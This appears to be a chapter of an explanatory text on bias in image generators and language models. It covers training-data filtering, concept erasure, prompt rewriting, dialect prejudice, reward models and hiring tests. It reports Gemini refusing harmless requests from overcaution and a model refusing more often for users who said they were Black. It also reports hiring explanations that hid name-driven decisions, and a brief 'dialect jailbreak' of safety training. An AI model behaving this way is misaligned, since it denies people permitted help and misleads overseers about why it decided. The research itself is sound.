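An image generator learns from captioned pictures to produce a new picture that fits a *prompt*, a written description such as "a photo of a surgeon". This prompt doesn't specify the surgeon's sex, race or age, so the generator fills them in with whatever its training made likely. Developers have tried to change these defaults by altering the training data or the prompt.

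### A filter that removed women

In 2022, OpenAI described how it prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To keep the model from generating graphic violence or sexual content, OpenAI trained classifiers to find such images and deleted them before training. It set strict cut-offs because adding data later is easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

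OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more images of men than of women, and the filtered version generated images of almost only men. Filtering had also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, and of "man" by only 6%.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even a perfectly accurate filter would delete more images of women. The classifiers may also be biased and flag harmless images of women too readily. Better classifiers would reduce these false alarms but would not change the imbalance in the original data.

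The average deletion rates are too similar to explain the CEO pictures on their own. If 30 of 100 photographs of CEOs show women, deleting 14% of the photographs of women and 6% of those of men leaves about 26 of women and 66 of men, so the share of women falls only from 30% to 28%. Either the filters deleted a far larger share of the photographs of female CEOs than of women in general, or the generator exaggerated the imbalance, as the model that named cooks in photographs did.

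### Restoring the original proportions

To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining photographs then show cats. Counting each dog photograph twice in training restores the original balance.

To avoid having to list every affected category, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets. The classifier estimated which dataset each image came from, and OpenAI gave the image the weight

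P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This works because the ratio equals that kind of image's share of the unfiltered data divided by its share of the filtered data. Dogs made up 1/2 of the unfiltered photographs and 1/3 of the filtered ones, so an ideal classifier that only distinguishes cats from dogs gives them a weight of 1.5. Cats get 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

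The classifier must not learn the filter's exact rule, because it would then classify every surviving image as one that the filter keeps and give them all the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on representations from a small version of CLIP, which picks up broad categories.

After OpenAI continued training the filtered model with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had revealed the problem. In the weighted captions, the 14% reduction shrank to about 1%, and the 6% reduction became an increase of about 1%. Caption words are only a rough measure of what pictures show, but the weights did almost exactly what OpenAI designed them to do.

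The weights restored the original imbalance but did not correct it. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women as CEOs, and OpenAI treated the bias of the original data as a separate, harder problem. A developer could instead choose weights that make women half of the CEOs in the training data, but would then face the same difficulty with unlabelled cues as in balancing photographs. Weights also can't bring back deleted pictures. If a filter removes every photograph of women at the beach, none remain to be given more weight.

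OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for its next generator, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data and, according to OpenAI, reduced its bias against generating images of women. Unlike reweighting, it kept images that the broad filters would have removed. But the model could then learn more of the content those filters had blocked, and OpenAI also had to check generated images for sexual content.

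### Erasing a concept from a finished generator

Developers can also remove unsafe content after training by changing a generator's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Researchers call this concept erasure too, but it aims to change the pictures, while the erasers for word embeddings hide an attribute from probes. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion, using 206 concepts that included everyday objects, celebrities, brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content.

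They also measured whether erasure shifted the generator's default person. They generated pictures from neutral prompts, such as "a person walking down a street", and from versions with "a man" and "a woman". The gender score is

similarity of "person" to "man" pictures − similarity of "person" to "woman" pictures

averaged over many prompts. A score above zero means that the default person looks more like a man. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005. After each of four methods had erased unsafe content, the score was between 0.006 and 0.011. Erasing harmless things could have the same effect. When a method called ESD removed everyday objects, the average score rose to 0.014. After it had removed cats, pictures of "two people riding on an elephant" looked clearly more like those of men.

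For ethnicity, some methods moved the default person towards white people and others moved it away from them. A fifth method, tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1, reduced both kinds of bias but failed to erase everyday objects. The changes in gender score are small and depend on how similarity is measured. The figures above come from CLIP, which compares what pictures depict. With a measure that compares visual structure instead, erasing unsafe content raised the gender score for two of the four methods and lowered it for the other two.

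Erasure can amplify bias, but the evidence doesn't show that it usually does. The cause is less clear than with the DALL·E 2 filters, because erasure deletes no training images. Wei and colleagues suggest that methods with more training steps shift the defaults further, but five methods are too few to establish that.

### Adding diversity to the prompt

If a skewed default comes from details the prompt leaves out, a developer can add the missing details. In 2022, OpenAI introduced a system-level technique intended to make images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, so the share who said this before the change can't have been above one in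 twelve, or about 8%.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT rewrites a vague request into a detailed prompt before DALL·E 3 receives it. In early tests, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to specify more varied people. For "a portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT then wrote several prompts describing different veterinarians.

Rewriting prompts is quick and needs no retraining, but it can change what the user asked for. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human. On OpenAI's tests of whether prompts came out as intended, the new instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second model to rewrite the prompts again raised it to as high as 77.1, but OpenAI launched the 64.0 version because it balanced quality against speed and complexity.

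### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google launched a feature that let its chatbot Gemini generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that within weeks, users were sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people. Google then paused the feature.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want only one ethnicity. He explained that the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly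 that, he wrote. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan did not explain whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both. But Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* that adding an instruction to the prompt is enough to produce similar errors in DALL·E 3. They collected 756 groups of participants in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders had taken part. For each picture, they scored how many of seven racial categories the generator had correctly included or left out.

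DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% with no diversity instruction, which means it got about a third of the categories wrong. Adding either of two common diversity instructions lowered the score to about 56.5%. When the researchers also retrieved facts about the participants and used them to write the prompt, the score rose to about 69%. An automatic classifier judged race from the faces, which adds some error to all of these scores.

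### When groups should be treated differently

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gemini pictures as one sign of a wider problem. Developers often treat any difference between groups as unfair, but a model can answer some questions correctly only by distinguishing between groups. For example, American law generally requires an employer to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap. The paper calls the ability to treat groups differently in such cases *difference awareness*. It calls the separate ability to distinguish between groups only when the question requires it *contextual awareness*.

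They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions and tested ten language models. In each set, half of the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them alike. Four sets are *descriptive*: their answers depend on facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are *normative*: their answers depend on values, such as whether a stereotype about one group is more harmful than the same remark about another.

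They used two scores:

- difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for one
- contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 700 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes in 300 of the 1,000 that don't. Both scores are 0.7. A model that always answers "treat them the same" gets all of the second set right, but its difference awareness is 0. Random answers score a third on both measures.

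GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on older fairness tests, which a model can often pass by ignoring group differences. On the new tests, they rarely scored above 0.75. The researchers then gave three of the larger models four standard debiasing instructions, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on the normative questions. Some factual answers also changed. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither men nor women were.

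The opposite instruction, to pay more attention to group differences, raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also drew distinctions where they shouldn't. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness.

The descriptive results are stronger evidence than the normative ones that general debiasing can do harm, because anyone can check the facts. A low normative score may only mean that a model doesn't share the researchers' values. For example, one set of questions is about whether a group deserves extra effort to increase its numbers in an occupation, and people disagree about that.

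### Instructions written for each prompt

These were language models, but language models now also interpret the prompts for many image generators. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared eight recent generators and found that the four that use a language model in this way produced more skewed pictures. Because the two groups of generators also differ in other ways, the researchers ran a more direct test on two of the generators by changing the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the language model. Their bias score ranges from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1, the greatest possible skew.

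| Instructions to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the developer's own | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| none | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| a fixed instruction to be fair | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| an instruction written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt helped only slightly, so most of the skew must come from elsewhere. The fixed instruction made the skew worse. In the last row, the language model identifies which stereotypes a prompt might trigger and writes an instruction that keeps everything the user specified and varies the rest. For example, "a female data engineer" stays female, but her ethnicity and age can vary. With this method, SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well than before, while Qwen-Image's matched them as well as before.

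Unlike a blanket instruction, this one takes account of what the user wrote. But the bias score is still lowest when groups appear in equal numbers, so an accurate picture of the Founding Fathers would count as highly biased. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system would avoid Gemini's mistakes.

### Which proportions are right?

For everyday prompts, too, the measured bias depends on what the pictures are compared with. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. A classifier labelled each picture as showing a man or a woman, and its labels matched those of one of the researchers on 48 of 50 pictures.

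| Version of Stable Diffusion | Pictures of men | Shortfall of women against the US workforce (points) | Average distance from 50% men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 29.1 |

Version 3 Medium comes closest of the four to the workforce figures, but it is no closer to equal numbers of men and women than version 1.5. A generator that exactly matched the workforce figures Gupta and Brown used for every occupation would score about 31 in the last column, because many of these occupations are mostly male or mostly female. Readers therefore can't use that column to tell an accurate generator from a distorted one.

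Whether pictures are compared with equal numbers or with the actual workforce matters less for some occupations than for others. Women make up 48% of American scientists but only 1–18% of the pictures of scientists, which is a large error by either standard. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 98% of pilots as men, which is far from equal numbers but close to the actual 91%. In a small comparison of five occupations, OpenAI's newer GPT-image-1 drew 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

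The problem extends beyond occupations. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) found skewed pictures for activities, places and objects. For example, pictures of people playing music showed mostly men. No labour statistics give the right proportion for prompts like that.

The choice of proportions has also become politically contentious. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) lists truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as the order's two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The official text, published by govinfo, gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and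 inclusion ahead of accuracy.

Google, Wang and colleagues and the order all treat such pictures as mistakes, but they disagree about what to remove. OpenAI and Google saw the skewed default as the unwanted pattern and added diversity to correct it, which in Gemini's case went too far. The order counts DEI among the "ideological dogmas" that should not influence a model's answers, so it can treat the correction itself as the unwanted pattern. It allows ideological judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, so it might permit a rewriting instruction that the developer discloses.

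The order still applies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to implement it. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for its own purchases and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory. Hickok (2026) criticises Vought's memo for letting vendors evaluate their own systems, which leaves them much freedom to decide what counts as neutral.

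## African American English: training on human feedback

An instruction added to a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. *Training on human feedback*, a common form of post-training, changes the model's weights. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. In the standard formula,

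chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

so a lead of two points means a predicted chance of 88%. Further training then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers use this to make models helpful and to discourage racist or otherwise offensive answers.

Text can reveal a person's race without mentioning it. African American English (AAE), also called African American Language, is a dialect that is scarce in training data. A model's *overt* associations appear when a prompt names a racial group, and its *covert* associations appear when only the dialect points to one. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, found that feedback training greatly improved the overt associations but had no clear effect on the covert ones.

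### Judging speakers by their dialect

Their method, *matched guise probing*, adapts a sociolinguistic technique from the 1960s in which people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. The researchers replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets:

1. Take a tweet in AAE and a version in standard American English with the same meaning. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".
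2. Put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says … tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to a word such as "lazy" as the continuation.
4. Compare the probabilities across all the texts:

association with AAE = average of log (P(word | AAE text) / P(word | standard text))

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. An average of zero means the dialect makes no difference. The researchers used 2,019 such pairs. Because speakers of different dialects tend to write about different topics, they also tested unpaired tweets and got similar results.

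The tests covered 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the covert associations were closest to the stereotypes reported in 1933, and were even less favourable.

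The models also matched speakers to 84 occupations. They associated standard English most strongly with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and AAE with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. How strongly they associated an occupation with AAE explained about 19% of the variation in occupational prestige.

In a hypothetical trial, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction over acquittal for 68.7% of the AAE texts and 62.1% of the standard ones. In a second trial, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder. The models then favoured death over a life sentence for 27.7% of the AAE texts and 22.8% of the standard ones.

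### What feedback changed

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it. Favourability is the average rating of the top adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, no feedback | GPT-3.5, feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives, race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
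| Favourability, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top adjectives, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small improvement in the last row was not statistically significant. The comparison involves only 18 measurements and one pair of models, which may differ in more than their training on human feedback, so it could have missed a modest effect. It would almost certainly have detected an improvement as large as the one in the second row.

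Larger models predicted AAE text more accurately and showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but they showed more covert prejudice.

### Newer models

Dialect still strongly affects the answers of more recent models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts and their writers. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the same text was in AAE instead of standard English.

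| Judgment | Average change (points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| self-disciplined | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

These averages come from only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg wrote by applying documented features of AAE. But the models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so a single company's training methods can't explain the pattern.

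In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average. The correction did not extend to every trait, since 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

A model's dialect bias also depends on whether it rates texts separately or side by side. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate two dialect versions of tweets on 12 traits from 1 to 5. Their main measure, Cohen's d, divides the average difference between paired ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when models rated each tweet separately. They generally grew when the two versions appeared together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.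 An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking for a similar side-by-side comparison.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side comparisons, this made the bias worse for two of the three models, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that overt associations are more favourable. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without giving a sample of their speech, whereas Kondapally and colleagues gave the models an AAE tweet and named its dialect. The label may simply have drawn attention to the dialect.

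In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested how two models treat the person asking for help, whereas the previous experiments had a model judge somebody else. They gave the models 2,219 unfinished sentences on race, gender, religion and politics and asked for a one-sentence response to each. The user either stated a profile, such as being a Black man who works as a sales executive, or gave the instruction in a dialect.

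One of the models, Gemma-3-12B, failed to do the task much more often for some users than for others. It gave an evasive reply, such as asking for the full prompt, 630 times when the user said they were Black and 116 times when the instruction was in AAE. Its estimated failure rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were White.

Haq and Saldías call the lower rate for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect bypasses the model's safety training. But most of the drop for AAE probably comes from leaving out the profile, because the control, an instruction in standard English with no profile, produced 95 evasive replies, slightly fewer than the instruction in AAE. Only Singlish, the Singaporean variety they tested, produced clearly fewer evasive replies than the control, with 16. Explicit refusals were also rare, at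 38 of 1,743 failures.

The answers also differed in tone. Compared with those for White users, they were slightly less negative when a user claimed to be Black and slightly more negative when the user wrote in AAE. Both differences were around half a percentage point on the researchers' measure. The AAE condition used a single wording, which the researchers prepared with help from a language model, so these results are weak evidence of how models respond to native speakers.

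### A difference that no rater sees

Feedback may correct one kind of association and miss the other because raters judge each message separately. Suppose a model suggests jobs to people who send it a short message. It suggests office work for 60 of 100 messages in standard English, and for 45 of 100 messages with the same content in AAE. A rater sees one message and two possible answers, perhaps "office assistant" and "warehouse worker". Both are polite and plausible, and neither is wrong for that person. Nobody compares the two sets of messages, so nobody notices the 15-point gap between them.

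The training objective has the same limitation. It raises the average of

r(prompt, answer)

and nothing in this average compares the answers to two versions of a prompt. An openly racist statement is different, because a rater can recognise it in a single answer and mark it down. The model can then learn to avoid such statements about African Americans without changing what it infers from "I be so happy".

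Hofmann and colleagues offer the related explanation that developers knew about overt racism and removed much of it through filtering and feedback, but had no measures against covert racism. Törnberg similarly suggests that developers correct what auditors can easily see. An auditor can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" and notice a lower score, but may not think to change the grammar. Both explanations are inferences from how the models behave, since neither study varied the feedback.

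*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) provides some further evidence from speech models. It compared their answers to speakers with different accents, and 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie, but the answers differed in helpfulness. One model's average helpfulness was 0.59 points higher for a Southern British accent than for an Eastern European one. Raters can notice rudeness in a single answer, but they need a second answer to notice that the advice could have been better. However, when a language model picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

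Hidden cues are not the only way past feedback training. Bai and colleagues (2025) used an indirect task in which the groups are visible. As *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a model receives a list of words and has to pair each with one of two groups. The score is

share of words in category 1 paired as the stereotype predicts + the same share for category 2 − 1

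Suppose the categories are pleasant and unpleasant words. A model that pairs 75% of the pleasant words with White people and 85% of the unpleasant words with Black people scores 0.6. A model that pairs words at random scores 0 on average, and a model that pairs every word with the same group also scores 0.

Haq and Saldías report that models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes, but showed significant bias on this task. The bias was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion, and larger models tended to show more. No single pairing amounts to a racist statement, so raters would have little reason to object to one. The 2026 paper repeated the test with models that reason before answering, and found that reasoning reduced some of the biases.

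If feedback fails because nobody compares the AAE and standard versions of a text, developers can build that comparison into training. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the rating it had originally given the standard version. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened eight of the 12 gaps when the model compared them side by side. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect depended on the wording and varied between runs.

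The fine-tuning used fewer than 2,000 pairs and one small model, so a larger effort might do better. It also trained the model only on separate ratings, which may explain why the improvement didn't carry over to comparisons.

### Reward models and mainstream English

Feedback can also introduce a bias if the reward model gives higher scores to one dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A program translated the prompts and answers into AAE by changing grammar and spelling. After translation, the reward models' accuracy at identifying the better answer fell by an average of 4 percentage points. In one case, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that gave the PIN away higher in AAE.

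All 17 reward models also gave the mainstream versions higher scores, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Clumsy translations may explain this, since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of one of the two translation tools' output at only 3 out of 5. The researchers also tested texts written by people, mostly AAE tweets with human translations into mainstream English. Six reward models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine significantly preferred AAE, and two showed no clear preference. This test is also limited, because the tweets were not responses to prompts and the researchers had to leave the prompt empty.

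In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) also found no consistent preference. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems and correct answers in standard English and AAE. Eight showed a significant overall preference, but its direction changed with the type of problem. On average, they favoured standard English for algorithms and AAE for logic and planning, and the effects were small. When the answers were single words, words found only in the AAE texts scored higher than words found only in the standard English texts.

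The evidence that reward models penalise AAE is weaker than the results on translated text suggest. Even a consistent penalty would mainly train a model to write mainstream English, and wouldn't directly train it to consider AAE speakers lazy. The more important finding for covert prejudice is that the reward models' preferences are too unstable to correct what a language model learned in pretraining.

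Dialect also remains detectable inside the model after post-training. Yang trained linear probes on nine post-trained models, and the probes distinguished AAE from standard English with at least 99% accuracy. As with race in X-rays, this shows only that the information is available. The matched guise experiments provide evidence that models use it.

### Race, formality or education?

Dialect can indicate more than race. In the full version of the tweet quoted above, the AAE text has "cus" where the standard one has "because", and plenty of people who don't speak AAE write "cus", so a model might be reacting to informal writing. Törnberg's results partly fit this explanation, because the largest changes are in professional tone and apparent education. A reader could call a message containing "ain't" unprofessional without assuming anything about the writer's race, but the 18-point drop in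 intelligence is much harder to justify that way.

Hofmann and colleagues examined eight features of AAE individually, such as the habitual "be" and "finna" ("about to"). Each one evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. They also found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against any departure from standard English adequately explained the results.

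Poor understanding of AAE may also contribute to the lower ratings models give its speakers, but it is probably not the main cause. Yang found that models' accuracy on reasoning questions was about 3 percentage points lower when the questions were in AAE. If poor understanding were the main cause of the prejudice, larger models should show less of it, but in the 2024 experiments they showed more.

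Low prestige is a stronger rival explanation. Kondapally and colleagues cite a study in which models associated some German dialects with more negative traits than standard German. Racial stereotypes probably don't explain this, so a model can penalise a dialect just because people look down on it. AAE is associated with both race and low prestige, and comparing it only with standard American English can't separate their effects.

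Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that was designed to separate the effects of race and prestige. They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison, and had ten models judge 260 sets of matching sentences as if choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. Models should penalise Nigerian Standard English along with AAE if race is the main cause, but treat it more like standard American English if prestige is. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

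Whether a model penalizes race or low prestige may make little difference to the people affected. If it penalizes AAE for sounding uneducated, the penalty still falls mainly on Black people, as can the effects of a lender's use of postcodes. But the distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because an instruction to ignore race, or an eraser that removes only race, could leave a penalty for low prestige in place.

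### From probes to decisions

The model judged each defendant from a single tweet, which is far less evidence than a court would have. It had almost nothing but the dialect to go on, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect dialect would have in a full case file. Steed and colleagues' work on occupations also showed that a pretrained model's associations can be a poor guide to its errors after fine-tuning. The figures for convictions and death sentences are therefore good evidence that the prejudice exists, but not estimates of what would happen in court.

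Tests with recorded speech show that the effect of a speaker's accent can depend on the task. *VIBE* (2026) gave audio models five tasks and measured how much the results varied with accent. In a check on 24 speakers, this variation averaged 8.25 for giving advice but only 1.97 for reviewing job candidates. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine models relatively robust to demographic differences between speakers. Neither result concerns AAE specifically, but they suggest that a bias found in one task may not be equally strong in another.

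For some uses, though, the probe is almost the same as the decision. Researchers and companies already use language models to label large numbers of texts as angry, toxic or professional, and Törnberg's experiment tested this kind of labeling. If a moderation system removes every post that a model labels toxic, a 9-point rise in that label for AAE means that the system removes more posts by AAE speakers, regardless of how the model answers direct questions about Black people.

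## Hiring with language models: anonymising, instructing and editing activations

The Amazon hiring tool that favoured men began in 2014 as a set of computer models that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them by men, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

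Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to these terms, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't sort applicants by other terms. The models recognised about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to common programming skills and more to verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to list as gendered. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

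An employer can now give résumés to a general-purpose language model without training anything. The employer can delete the applicants' names first, or instruct the model to ignore race and sex. An employer that runs the model itself can also edit the *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

### Instructions that stop working

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested anti-bias instructions on 111 real information technology résumés. They gave each résumé names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the applicant. The qualifications stayed the same, so any consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns.

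Every prompt contained one of four instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were about 2 percentage points or less.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9 points. Across all the prompts, including some with a strict limit on how many applicants to accept, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

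It was hard to predict which details would matter. When the commercial models had to give their reasoning before answering, the gap caused by Meta's details disappeared. It came back when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it left gaps of a similar size.

The simple test may also have looked reassuring because the four open models recommended 86–95% of applicants for interview under the simple prompt, compared with 40–83% with the realistic details. A slight preference for one group changes the decision only for applicants near the cut-off, and there are few of those when a model accepts almost everyone.

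The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also checked Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés where the decision changed with the name, and found no mention there either. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that skills from a government career were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Either explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have to compare the two to notice the problem.

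In another test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, stating that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Even without names, the open models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges also differ in reputation and other ways, so race may not explain the whole gap.

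### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's remedy, *affine concept editing*, changes the activations instead of the prompt. For race, it works as follows in each layer of the network:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation across the activations, and rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
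3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along this direction: b = (r₊ · u + r₋ · u) / 2.
4. When the model processes a résumé, replace every activation v with v − (v · u − b) u.

The first three steps happen once, in advance. The researchers found a second direction for gender in the same way and applied both corrections together.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, which makes b 4.5. A résumé might produce the activation (6, 3) with one name and (3, −1) with another. These lie at 6 and 1 along u. The edit moves both to 4.5, which makes both activations (5.1, 1.8), so the model can no longer treat them differently. In a real network, a name also affects activations in other directions, so the match would not be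 exact.

Using the midpoint keeps activations in the range that later layers learned to work with. Setting the position along u to zero would be simpler, but zero is far below both averages in the example, and in early trials this edit left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The scaling in step 2 also helped preserve the models' general ability, but because of it the edited group averages may not be exactly equal, so the method lacks LEACE's guarantee against linear probes. The method is meant to equalise decisions, even if a probe might still detect group differences in the activations.

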